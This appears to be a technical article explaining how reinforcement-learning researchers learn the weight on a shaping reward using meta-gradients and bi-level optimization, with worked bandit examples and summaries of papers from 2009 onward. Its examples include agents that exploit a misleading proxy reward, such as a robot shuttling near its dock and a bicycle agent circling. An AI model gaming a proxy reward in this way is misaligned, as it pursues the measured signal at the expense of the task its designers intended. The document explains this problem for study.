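# Learning the weight on a shaping reward by meta-gradient and bi-level optimization

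## What is being learned when a shaping reward's weight is learned?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events, and it defines the task. When the events that matter are rare, designers often add a second, more frequent reward for signs of progress, and must then decide how much weight to give it. Usually an engineer tries a few values and keeps the best. Since 2009, researchers have also developed optimization procedures that adjust this weight, or the whole extra reward, so that the agent does better at the original task.

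### Rewards, returns and policies

Take a wheeled robot that must find its charging dock. At each time step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$ (its position, say) and picks an action $a_t$. It earns a reward of 1 when it docks, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. This is the *true reward*, the one that defines the task; papers also call it the extrinsic or environment reward. The *true return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its true rewards,

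$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes late reward worth less than early reward. A *policy* $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The designer wants a high $J(\theta)$, the expected true return of the policy.

Policy-gradient methods raise $J$ by climbing its slope. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, write the slope in its simplest form as

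$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big],$$

with $G_t$ the return from step $t$ onwards. In words: after an episode, make each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The formula also shows why rare rewards hurt. If the robot never reaches the dock, every $G_t$ is zero and so is the estimated slope. An untrained robot that docks once in a thousand episodes learns nothing from the other 999.

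So the designer adds a bonus $f$ of 1 for every step that brings the robot nearer to the dock. A frequent, easily computed reward that stands in for progress is a *proxy reward*. A proxy reward added to the true reward $r$ during training is a *shaping reward*, and its multiplier $w$ is the *shaping weight*. The policy trains on $r + wf$, but the designer still judges it on $r$ alone.

Even a small $w$ can change the optimal policy. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, steps away from the dock carry no penalty, and the episode has no time limit. One step from the dock, the robot can finish and collect $1 + w$, or it can shuttle back and forth forever and collect $w$ on every second step, for a discounted total of about $49.7w$. Shuttling is better once $w$ exceeds roughly 0.02, so a bonus worth about a fiftieth of the reward for docking is enough to make avoiding the dock optimal. A proxy is a *misleading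 proxy* if, at its given weight, it makes a policy optimal that is not optimal for the true reward. The term applies to the proxy and its weight together, since the same bonus is harmless at $w = 0.01$.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

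### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer picks a potential $\Phi$, any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If $\Phi$ rises towards the dock, the robot earns something for approaching and pays it back for retreating. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and with a potential of zero at the end only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no action can change.

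The guarantee is that every optimal policy for $r + F$ is also optimal for $r$, and vice versa. Klassen (2016) goes through the proof in a slide presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$ gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, so the shaped values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of the actions stays the same. The same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

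Klassen's toy version of the bicycle example has four states in a row, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal. If each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back net +1, so the agent can accumulate reward indefinitely by repeating them. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the step back loses the 3 gained by the step forward. The pair then nets −2, the same as with no bonus.

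Adding an arbitrary proxy to the reward can change which policies are optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a difference of potentials may produce suboptimal policies. Many proxies available to designers, such as a bonus for speed or a score from a learned judge, were not built as differences of a potential.

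Multiplying $F$ by a constant $w$ gives another potential-based shaping reward, with potential $w\Phi$, so by the theorem, tuning $w$ can change how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. If the weight varies with state and action, the product generally loses the potential-based form and the guarantee with it. Changing the weight during training raises a further difficulty, because the classical result assumes a fixed potential, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the result to potentials that vary over time.

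### The bi-level problem

For a proxy without the guarantee, the weight matters to the outcome, and one can try to choose it by its outcome. Write $\eta$ for whatever parameters determine the weight. The problem is then

$$\max_\eta \; J\big(\theta^*(\eta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\eta) \in \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \,\big(r_t + w_\eta f_t\big)\Big].$$

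The constraint is the *inner loop*, which trains the policy on the combined reward. The maximization over $\eta$ is the *outer loop*, whose objective is true return alone. The outer loop can follow the *meta-gradient*, which is the derivative of true return with respect to the weight, taken through one or more policy updates.

If the inner loop found the best policy for any reward, a weight of zero would already give the highest possible true return, and no shaping reward could improve on it. Shaping helps only because real training stops early, explores badly or uses a policy too simple for the task. In practice, $\theta^*(\eta)$ therefore has to mean the policy that a particular learner reaches with a particular amount of training, and the right weight depends on that learner as well as on the task.

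Methods differ in what they let $\eta$ describe.

| Learned object | Reward in the inner loop | What it could do for the docking robot |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar $w$ | $r + wf$ | Turn the whole approach bonus up or down |
| One weight per proxy | $r + \sum_i w_i f_i$ | Keep the approach bonus and drop a bonus for speed |
| A weight for each state and action | $r + w_\eta(s,a)\,f$ | Cancel the approach bonus in a dead-end aisle and keep it elsewhere |
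| A whole reward function | $r + r_\eta(s,a)$, or $r_\eta$ alone | Charge for retreating, which no given proxy does |

A weight, however finely it varies, can only rescale what the proxy already contains. The approach bonus is zero when the robot retreats, so no weight can make it penalize that step, but a learned reward function can. When the agent generates such a reward internally, it is called an *intrinsic reward*. Zheng, Oh and Singh multiply their intrinsic reward by a coefficient and add it to the true reward. They did not learn the coefficient, but tried six values between 0.003 and 0.05 on Atari games. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the policy trains on the learned reward alone.

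Learning a separate weight for each state-action pair takes more data than learning a single weight. A robot with 100 positions and four actions has 400 weights instead of one, and the designer must infer all of them from the same true returns.

### The optimal reward problem

The outer loop is older than the gradient methods for running it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked how evolution might choose what an animal finds rewarding. They separated a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function on which the agent learns. An *optimal reward function* is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when this agent, with its own learning algorithm, lives by it:

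$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\;\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[\,F(h)\,],$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn from some distribution, $h$ is the history of the agent learning in $E$ with reward $r$, and $F$ is here the fitness. Replace fitness by true return and this is the outer loop above. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe the same split as one between a reward that evaluates behaviour and a reward that guides it.

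One of the 2009 experiments amounts to a search for a shaping weight. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counts only eating, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and an agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that assign a value to each combination of hunger and thirst. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Thirst was therefore a useful proxy, but its weight had to be about right. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell off quickly on both sides, and agents with too large a penalty drank so much that they seldom ate.

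*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a simulated bird that looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird can see the worm only when standing on it, and each time it eats, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. It plans with a model that wrongly treats what it currently sees as the full state of the world. Its reward has two weights, one on eating and one on novelty, meaning actions it has not tried recently in its current location. With all the weight on eating, which is the true reward, the bird ate 1.09 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best pair of weights the search found, 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, gave 408.7.

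The true reward fails here because the model predicts worms where the bird ate before, so the bird gets stuck waiting for them. The novelty term makes it search the corridors one after another. Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the optimal policy, and the policy that looks optimal to this bird is the problem. A short life can also limit an agent, because its lifetime fitness then depends more on how fast it learns than on the policy it would eventually learn.

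If the agent's limits explain the advantage of a substitute reward, the advantage should disappear when the limits are removed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the same corridors with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With zero steps of planning, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. With eight or more, it could plan far enough to reach the worm from anywhere, and no substitute improved on the true reward. In between, the substitute helped a good deal, in some cases as much as two further steps of planning. So a weight that helps a weak learner may not help a stronger one, which is a reason to relearn the weight after improving the learner.

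All this early work searched by brute force or by sampling. For a second experiment of 2009, in which food sat in boxes that the agent had to open, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. They searched exhaustively because they wanted to show what good rewards look like, and they left efficiency for later. A full sweep reveals the whole landscape, including the narrow peak in the thirst penalty, but it takes a lot of computation. The article that followed averaged over 200 sampled environments with lives of at least 10,000 steps, or more than 100 billion simulated steps for each setting of the learning algorithm, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of features. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the sweep with gradient steps for agents that plan, and Zheng, Oh and Singh later did the same for agents that learn by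 policy gradient.

### Sparse and noisy true returns

The searches could simulate many agent lifetimes with little compute, and the simulator counted every worm correctly. By definition, an optimal reward never does worse in expected fitness than the true reward, as long as the true reward is among the candidates. This guarantee applies to the exact expectation, but a designer outside a simulator has only an estimate of it.

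True returns are *sparse* when most episodes carry no information about the true reward. If the docking robot succeeds once in a thousand episodes, a batch of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no success, in which case it provides no basis for preferring one weight to another. The approach bonus gives the inner loop something to learn from on most steps, but the outer loop still depends on dockings alone. A helpful bonus will in time produce more dockings, and these are evidence that it helps. But a robot that shuttles in front of its dock gets a true return of zero in every episode, as does one that has not yet learned anything, so true returns can't distinguish the two.

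*Noisy* returns are a separate difficulty. The recorded true reward differs at random from the correct one because a contact sensor misfires or two judges disagree. This noise adds to the ordinary variation between episodes, which would remain even if every record were perfect. Bahrpeyma adds that rewards can be coarse, meaning that someone scores a whole episode without saying which of its decisions were good.

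Expert judgement can have all of these defects together. Suppose a hospital robot logs 10,000 runs, and the safety engineers whose opinion defines success have time to score only 20. The proxy is recorded for every run, but the other 9,980 runs have no true return. A designer who fills in the missing returns with zeros treats unwatched runs as if they were failed dockings, which lowers the average for reasons unrelated to the robot. If the 20 scored runs are split evenly between two candidate weights, and the scores for each weight have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.45 points. An improvement of a tenth of a point would be too small to detect.

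## How can the gradient of true return tell a helpful proxy from a misleading one?

Comparing two weights by the policies they produce requires two training runs and, as in the hospital robot example, many true returns. Gradient methods need only one run. At each policy update, they calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the update and whether that change would have raised or lowered true return.

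### Differentiating one policy update

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected true return, as before, and let $P(\theta)$ be the expected discounted sum of the proxy reward $f$ under the same policy. The agent trains on $r + wf$, so its objective is $J + wP$. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ moves the policy parameters to

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\nabla J(\theta) + w\,\nabla P(\theta)\big).$$

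The old parameters $\theta$ were in place before this update, so the current weight enters only through the last term, and $d\theta'/dw = \alpha\nabla P(\theta)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dw} = \nabla J(\theta') \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{dw} = \alpha \,\nabla J(\theta') \cdot \nabla P(\theta).$$

This is the one-step meta-gradient. The outer loop multiplies it by a step size $\beta$ of its own and adds the result to $w$.

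The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. Here $\nabla P$ is the direction in which the proxy pushes the policy, and $\nabla J$ is the direction in which true return rises fastest. The weight therefore rises when the proxy's push increases true return and falls when the push decreases it.

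The true gradient in this formula is evaluated at the new policy's parameters, $\theta'$. Zheng and colleagues apply the same chain rule to a learned reward and note that estimating this gradient requires a second episode, generated by the updated policy. When $\alpha$ is small, the old and new policies are nearly the same, so evaluating both gradients at $\theta$ makes little difference.

The weight appears on the right-hand side only through $\theta'$. At a given policy, the formula gives almost the same answer for a weight of 0.001 as for 0.1, even if the proxy is harmless at 0.001 and misleading at 0.1.

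No action can change the sum of a potential-based shaping reward over an episode, so $\nabla P$ is exactly zero and the weight does not change. Such a reward can still speed up learning by making sampled gradients less noisy, but a formula built from exact gradients does not capture that benefit.

### A three-action bandit

Suppose each episode is a single choice among three actions, which makes the task a *bandit*. The actions succeed with probability 0.02, 0.015 and 0, and a success gives a true reward of 1. The proxy reward is 1 for the second action and 0 for the others. With weight $w$ on the proxy, the expected combined rewards are 0.02, $0.015 + w$ and 0, so any weight above 0.005 makes the second action optimal under the combined reward. A policy that settles on that action loses a quarter of the attainable true return.

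The policy is a softmax, which turns a preference $\theta_i$ for each action into a probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. If $p_i$ is the success rate of action $i$ and $f_i$ its proxy reward, the exact gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(p_i - J), \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(f_i - P).$$

Each gradient raises the preference for actions whose reward is above the policy's current average and lowers it for the rest. The table gives both gradients and their products at two policies.

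| Policy | Action | True gradient | Proxy gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | +0.00278 | −0.111 | −0.000309 |
| | 2 | +0.00111 | +0.222 | +0.000247 |
| | 3 | −0.00389 | −0.111 | +0.000432 |
| | Sum | | | **+0.00037** |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | +0.00125 | −0.25 | −0.0003125 |
| | 2 | −0.00125 | +0.25 | −0.0003125 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Sum | | | **−0.000625** |

At the uniform policy, the average success rate is about 0.0117. The second action beats that average, so moving towards it improves true return for now. The third action gives the largest positive entry, because the proxy steers the policy away from this useless choice and so improves true return. The inner product is positive, so $w$ rises.

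At (0.5, 0.5, 0), which a softmax can approach but not reach, the average is 0.0175. The second action is now below average and avoiding the third brings no further gain, so the inner product is negative and $w$ falls. If the first two actions are equally likely, the inner product changes sign when the probability of the third drops to about 0.22.

Only the policy differs between the two halves of the table; the task, the proxy and the threshold of 0.005 are the same. The gradient measures how much slightly increasing the proxy's weight would help the agent's current policy, not whether the proxy ranks the best action first.

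If an agent follows the gradient from the uniform policy, with $w = 0$ and both step sizes set to 1, the weight passes 0.005 after about 15 updates. The outer loop has therefore turned a harmless proxy into a misleading one, although every gradient it used was correct. The weight keeps rising to about 0.02 and starts to fall only after about 150 updates, when the policy already picks the second action more than half the time.

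These figures assume exact gradients. An agent would also face a lot of noise if it had to estimate the gradients from such rare successes, and it would follow a different derivative if it trained its policy to convergence before each change of weight.

The one-step formula can also make the opposite error and reduce a weight that would have helped later. In *AMFT*, He, Feng and Li (2025) use a one-step derivative to balance imitation against reward in training language models, and they acknowledge its "inherent myopia". This derivative cannot credit a weight that lowers the validation score now but makes better training possible several steps later.

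### Weights that depend on state and action

The derivation carries over to a weight $w_\eta(s,a)$ that varies with the situation. Let $d_\theta(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode. The proxy's part of the training objective is then $\sum_{s,a} w_\eta(s,a)\, f(s,a)\, d_\theta(s,a)$, and the same two steps give

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = \alpha \sum_{s,a} \big[\nabla J(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a)\big]\; f(s,a)\; \nabla_\eta w_\eta(s,a).$$

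Suppose each state-action pair has its own weight. If the proxy is positive for a pair, its weight rises when taking that action more often in that state increases true return. If the proxy is zero, the derivative of true return with respect to that weight is also zero.

An agent doesn't know $d_\theta$, but it can work from sampled episodes. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, estimate the effect of $\eta$ on the policy as

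$$\nabla_\eta \theta' \approx \alpha \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t f(s_i^t, a_i^t)\, \nabla_\eta w_\eta(s_i^t, a_i^t),$$

where $i$ runs over the sampled actions and $t$ over the steps that followed each of them. The inner sum collects the later proxy rewards, each multiplied by the sensitivity of its weight to $\eta$. Multiplying the whole expression by the gradient of true return gives the update for $\eta$. Hu and colleagues treat the old parameters $\theta$ as a constant here, as in the scalar case.

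In the bandit, separate weights for the three actions would change nothing, because the proxy rewards only one of them. They matter once there are several states. Suppose the agent meets one of two copies of the bandit with equal probability, can tell them apart, and keeps separate preferences for each. Its policy is still uniform in the first copy and has reached (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the second. Each gradient is multiplied by one half, so before multiplication by $\alpha$ the derivative is +0.000093 for the first copy's weight, which rises, and −0.000156 for the second's, which falls. The derivative for a single shared weight is the sum, −0.000064, so that weight falls in both copies, even though more of the proxy would still help in the first.

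Separate weights do not fix the short-sightedness, however, because the first copy's weight will still climb past 0.005. In a neural network, states share parameters, so a push in one state also changes behaviour in others, and the derivatives no longer separate as neatly.

### Meta-gradient reinforcement learning

The same chain rule works for any setting that enters a differentiable update. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as $\theta' = \theta + u(\tau, \theta, \eta)$, where $\tau$ is a sample of experience and $\eta$ holds the settings to be learned. Differentiating gives

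$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}\Big)\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \eta}.$$

The first term carries forward $\eta$'s influence through earlier updates. Its matrix is large and takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues replace the expression with a running trace, $z' = \mu z + \partial u/\partial\eta$, where $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly past influence fades. In their large experiments they set $\mu = 0$, so the trace includes only the latest update's influence. For a shaping weight, the trace is then $\alpha\nabla P$, the derivative found above.

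The principle of learning from one stretch of experience and then measuring the result on the next is credited to Richard Sutton, who used it in 1992 to adapt learning rates in supervised learning and called it online cross-validation. Later work has applied it widely. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) lists discount factors, intrinsic rewards and auxiliary tasks among the things a meta-gradient can learn.

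The second stretch of experience matters because the meta-gradient is a product of two estimates. If the same episodes supply both, their errors are correlated, and the product of the errors does not average out to zero. Xu and colleagues criticize Zheng, Oh and Singh's method for reusing samples in this way. Their own Atari agent also used each trajectory for both estimates, though they describe each piece of experience as validation data for the others.

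*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* learns two settings of the return rather than a shaping weight: the discount factor $\gamma$, and a parameter $\lambda$ that governs how far the agent relies on observed rewards instead of its own value estimates. One small experiment nevertheless comes close to testing whether the method can tell useful rewards from useless ones. In a chain of ten steps, a fixed reward of 0.1 alternates with a random reward that averages zero. With a separate discount factor for each state, the method learned high discount factors at the informative steps and low ones at the random steps, which cuts much of the noise out of the return. The agent only had to predict returns, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would drift towards the wrong action while the discount factors were being learned.

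The large test used 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training on each. When games started from positions reached by human players, the baseline agent, with a hand-tuned discount of 0.995, had a median score of 211.9% of human performance. Learning the discount raised this to 267.9%, and learning both the discount and $\lambda$ raised it to 292.9%. The gains were smaller from the standard starting positions, where the baseline scored 257.1%, learning the discount gave 275.5%, and learning both gave 287.6%. Learning $\lambda$ alone reduced the score to 246.5%. These results show that a greedy one-step gradient can improve a large agent, at least on games whose scores provide plenty of feedback.

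Part of that success depended on giving the policy and value networks the current discount as an input. Without it, the median from human starting positions dropped to 183%, well below the untouched baseline. Xu and colleagues had warned that a value estimate learned under one discount becomes inaccurate when the discount changes. Changing the shaping weight creates the same problem, because the value network then predicts a combined reward that the agent no longer trains on.

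### Weighting auxiliary losses by gradient similarity

Neural network researchers arrived at the same inner product while working on a different problem. They often train a network on an *auxiliary loss*, a second objective such as predicting the next image or imitating a teacher, in the hope that it helps with the main task. Like a shaping reward, an auxiliary loss needs a weight. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) first consider greedily choosing, at each step, the weight that most reduces the main loss after one update. They judge that this takes too much computation and instead use the cosine of the angle between the main and auxiliary gradients. In one version, the cosine is the weight, with negative values set to zero. In the other, which they preferred because a sign is easier to estimate than a size, the auxiliary gradient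 is added in full if the cosine is at least zero and is otherwise dropped.

Their introductory example has a single parameter $\theta$, with main loss $(\theta - 10)^2$ and auxiliary loss $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ increases, so the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta = 5$, reducing the auxiliary loss moves $\theta$ towards 0, away from the main loss's minimum at 10. As in the bandit, whether the auxiliary loss helps depends on the learner's current parameters.

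Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps their rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss, though their abstract claims only convergence to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The rule converges because the added vector never points against the main gradient. It also keeps no memory of earlier steps, so in the bandit with exact gradients it would drop the proxy as soon as the inner product turned negative, while a learned weight of 0.02 has to come down gradually. But the theorem doesn't guarantee speed, and Du and colleagues construct a case in which the rule slows learning down. The theorem is also of little use when rewards are sparse, because a policy that almost never succeeds is already close to a point of zero gradient.

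Their gridworld experiment comes close to a test with a misleading proxy. A teacher learned to navigate a 15-by-15 grid with rewards of 5 and 10. The experimenters then removed the rewards of 10 and trained a student, with imitation of the teacher as the auxiliary loss. They repeated this for 1,000 such pairs of grids. After 10,000 steps, students trained on reward alone averaged slightly above 1 point, and students that only imitated got 0. Adding the two gradients gave 1 point, and the cosine rules gave about 3. The students evidently learned general navigation from the teacher but stopped imitating it where it headed for the removed rewards.

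When student and teacher had the same task, so that imitation was right everywhere, plain addition did better than the cosine rules. Du and colleagues attributed this to noise, because they computed the similarity from a single sample of the policy gradient. A noisy estimate can thus make the rule discard a helpful auxiliary loss. The rule can also be slow to block a harmful one. In an image-recognition test with unrelated auxiliary classes, it began to do so only at around step 15,000. In another test, with handwritten digits rotated by 135 degrees as the auxiliary task, the error was 2.11% without the auxiliary task, 2.50% with it and 2.37% under the rule. The rule therefore removed about a third of the added error, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.12 to 0.19 points.

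Close alignment between the proxy's gradient and the gradient of true return is only limited evidence that the proxy is helpful. Du and colleagues point out that when the two gradients are parallel, adding the auxiliary task amounts to raising the learning rate. The same holds for a shaping weight. If the proxy is identical to the true reward, the inner product is $\|\nabla J\|^2$, which is never negative, so $w$ keeps rising and the only effect is longer steps. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) finds a related effect when the weights on the two tasks must add up to one. More weight on the auxiliary task then slows learning on the main task, which can be an advantage. In the linear case, an even split halves the main-task error however weakly the two tasks are correlated. An improvement after a change of weight is therefore weak evidence that the proxy contains anything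 useful.

Lin, Baweja and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Auxiliary Task Weighting for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a weight that accumulates over training. They differentiate the speed at which the main loss falls and get $\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{main}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{aux}}$. This is the one-step formula again, with the gradients' lengths included as well as the angle between them. In a toy problem, the main loss is $x^2 + y^2$, one auxiliary loss has its minimum at (0.5, 0.5), and another is the negative of the main loss. With all weights fixed at 1, the main loss and its negative cancel and the learner ends up at the wrong point, but with learned weights it finds the right minimum. The weight on the adversarial loss drops at once, because that loss opposes the main one everywhere. The weight on the other auxiliary loss first rises and then falls, because that loss helps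 when the learner is far from the goal and hinders when it is close, much like the proxy in the bandit.

On three Atari games and three simulated robot tasks, Lin and colleagues summed the inner product over five successive updates before changing the weights. Their method learned faster than the cosine on/off rule, with five random seeds per method. Their auxiliary losses were tasks such as reconstructing an image or predicting which action the agent had taken, which mainly shape the network's internal features. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that such losses can be worth keeping even when their gradients have little in common with the reward gradient, because the features may prove useful later. A shaping reward directly affects which actions the agent chooses, so a weight that is slow to fall does more harm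 than it would on an auxiliary loss, because the agent trains towards the wrong policy while the weight stays too high.

Lin and colleagues also ran their method with a weight change after every update, and it did much worse than the five-step version. Using five updates could help by capturing longer-term effects or by averaging out noise. To separate these explanations, they tested a third version that used the one-step formula but changed the weights only every fifth update, with five times the data. Its performance fell between the other two, so both effects had helped. Even the five-step version is only an approximation, because it ignores how changing the weight at one update alters the gradients at the next.

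## Can a whole intrinsic reward be learned from the task return?

The chain rule can train the weight on a given proxy, and it can also train a complete reward function, whose parameters $\eta$ set the reward for every state and action. An early version of this idea, from 2010, was for agents that choose actions by planning.

### Differentiating through a planner

Sorg and colleagues called their method PGRD, for "policy gradient for reward design". Before each decision, the agent uses a model of its environment to look $d$ steps ahead. It uses the reward function $r_\eta$ to compute a score $Q^d(s,a)$ for each action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a given model and planning depth, the reward parameters $\eta$ therefore determine the policy.

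To find how true return changes with $\eta$, PGRD multiplies two derivatives. Standard policy-gradient methods already estimate how return changes with the action probabilities. How those probabilities change with the reward depends on the planner, and follows from

$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(s,a) = \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(s', b^*),$$

where $T$ is the agent's model and $b^*$ is the action with the highest score in $s'$. This is the planning calculation itself with gradients in place of rewards, so the agent can do both at once. At depth zero the score of an action is simply its reward, and PGRD reduces to an ordinary policy-gradient method. The reward function is then just another way of writing down a policy.

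Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD converges if the agent's model stays fixed, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. The proof also requires a small penalty that keeps the reward parameters bounded, and the agent must never reach a point where the policy is not differentiable. The parameters then settle at a stable equilibrium of an approximate gradient, which is typically a local optimum of true return. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't guarantee the best reward. The foraging experiments didn't meet all of its conditions, because they used a constant step size and no penalty, and in some of them the agent learned its model during the run.

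The main tests used the bird and the three corridors again. When the bird could see the worm, learning the reward helped at every planning depth below six, averaged over 130 trials. At depth six the bird could always plan as far as the worm and, as in the earlier tests, gained nothing from a substitute reward. Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird a wrong model that had no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but birds of every planning depth eventually reached the best possible return. The researchers had to start the reward parameters near zero in that test because starting from the true reward led to very poor exploration.

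The results also depended on the form of the reward function. A table with one entry for each observation and action can produce any policy, and birds at every depth approached the optimum with it. With a compact reward based on how recently a bird had visited a place or tried an action there, birds at depths three to five learned faster, but those at depths below three levelled off short of the optimum.

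The last experiment came closer to learning a shaping weight. In Acrobot, a two-link arm must swing its tip up to a target height by applying torque at the elbow. The learned reward was a weighted sum of features, including the height of the tip, which other researchers had used as a reward on its own. Over 80 trials, agents that learned the weights did better than agents that planned with the true reward alone. Sorg and colleagues did not report the final weight on the height.

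### From planners to learning agents

A planner responds to a new reward at its next decision, but a policy-gradient agent changes its behavior only when its policy is updated, so the outer loop has to differentiate through that update. LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"), a 2018 method by Zheng and colleagues, does this. Each iteration has five steps.

1. The policy $\pi_\theta$ generates an episode.

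2. The agent updates the policy on the mixed reward $r + c\,r_\eta$, where $c$ is a fixed coefficient. If $G^{\text{mix}}_t$ is the discounted sum of mixed rewards from step $t$ onwards, the update is
$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{mix}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

3. The agent differentiates this update with respect to $\eta$. Only the learned part of the reward depends on $\eta$, so
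$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha c \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

4. The agent estimates how true return changes with the new parameters:
$$\nabla_{\theta'} J \approx G_t\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

5. The agent multiplies the results of steps 3 and 4 and moves $\eta$ in that direction with step size $\beta$.

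Zheng and colleagues reuse the first episode for step 4 instead of generating a second. They correct for the change in policy with an *importance ratio*, the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old. If the update raised that probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the step gets a weight of 1.5. This halves the number of episodes but makes the errors in the two factors of the product correlated.

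The three-action bandit illustrates the benefit of the extra freedom. Each action gets its own learned reward, starting at zero, and $c = 1$. At the uniform policy, the exact derivatives of true return with respect to the three rewards are $+0.00093$, $+0.00037$ and $-0.00130$, before multiplication by $\alpha$. The value for the second action equals the earlier derivative for the proxy's weight, since the proxy rewards only that action. But the first action's reward now rises two and a half times as fast as the second's. It stays higher for the rest of training, so the learned reward never makes the second action optimal.

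The scalar weight went wrong in this task because the proxy could push the policy in only one direction, whereas a learned reward can push it in any direction. In this example, however, the learned reward only makes the agent's update steps longer, as a proxy identical to the true reward would, because its derivatives at the uniform policy are one third of the true gradient. A learned reward could do more in a task with many time steps, where it can immediately reward an action whose true reward comes later.

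### Tests within a single task

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, adding it to a standard policy-gradient algorithm called A2C. They ran each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps. The agent with the learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, by more than 10% on nine of them. The gains ranged from 2% on Double Dunk to 189% on Up'n Down, with a median of 14%. A simpler alternative, a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive, did better than the learned reward on Space Invaders and Asterix and worse on the other 13 games.

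However, the comparison favoured the learned reward. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of the mixing coefficient $c$ and four of another coefficient in the training loss, then plotted the best results, while plain A2C ran with its default settings. Even if all 24 combinations were equally good, the best of their 24 averages would lie about two standard errors above the common mean. Some of the smaller gains could come from this selection alone.

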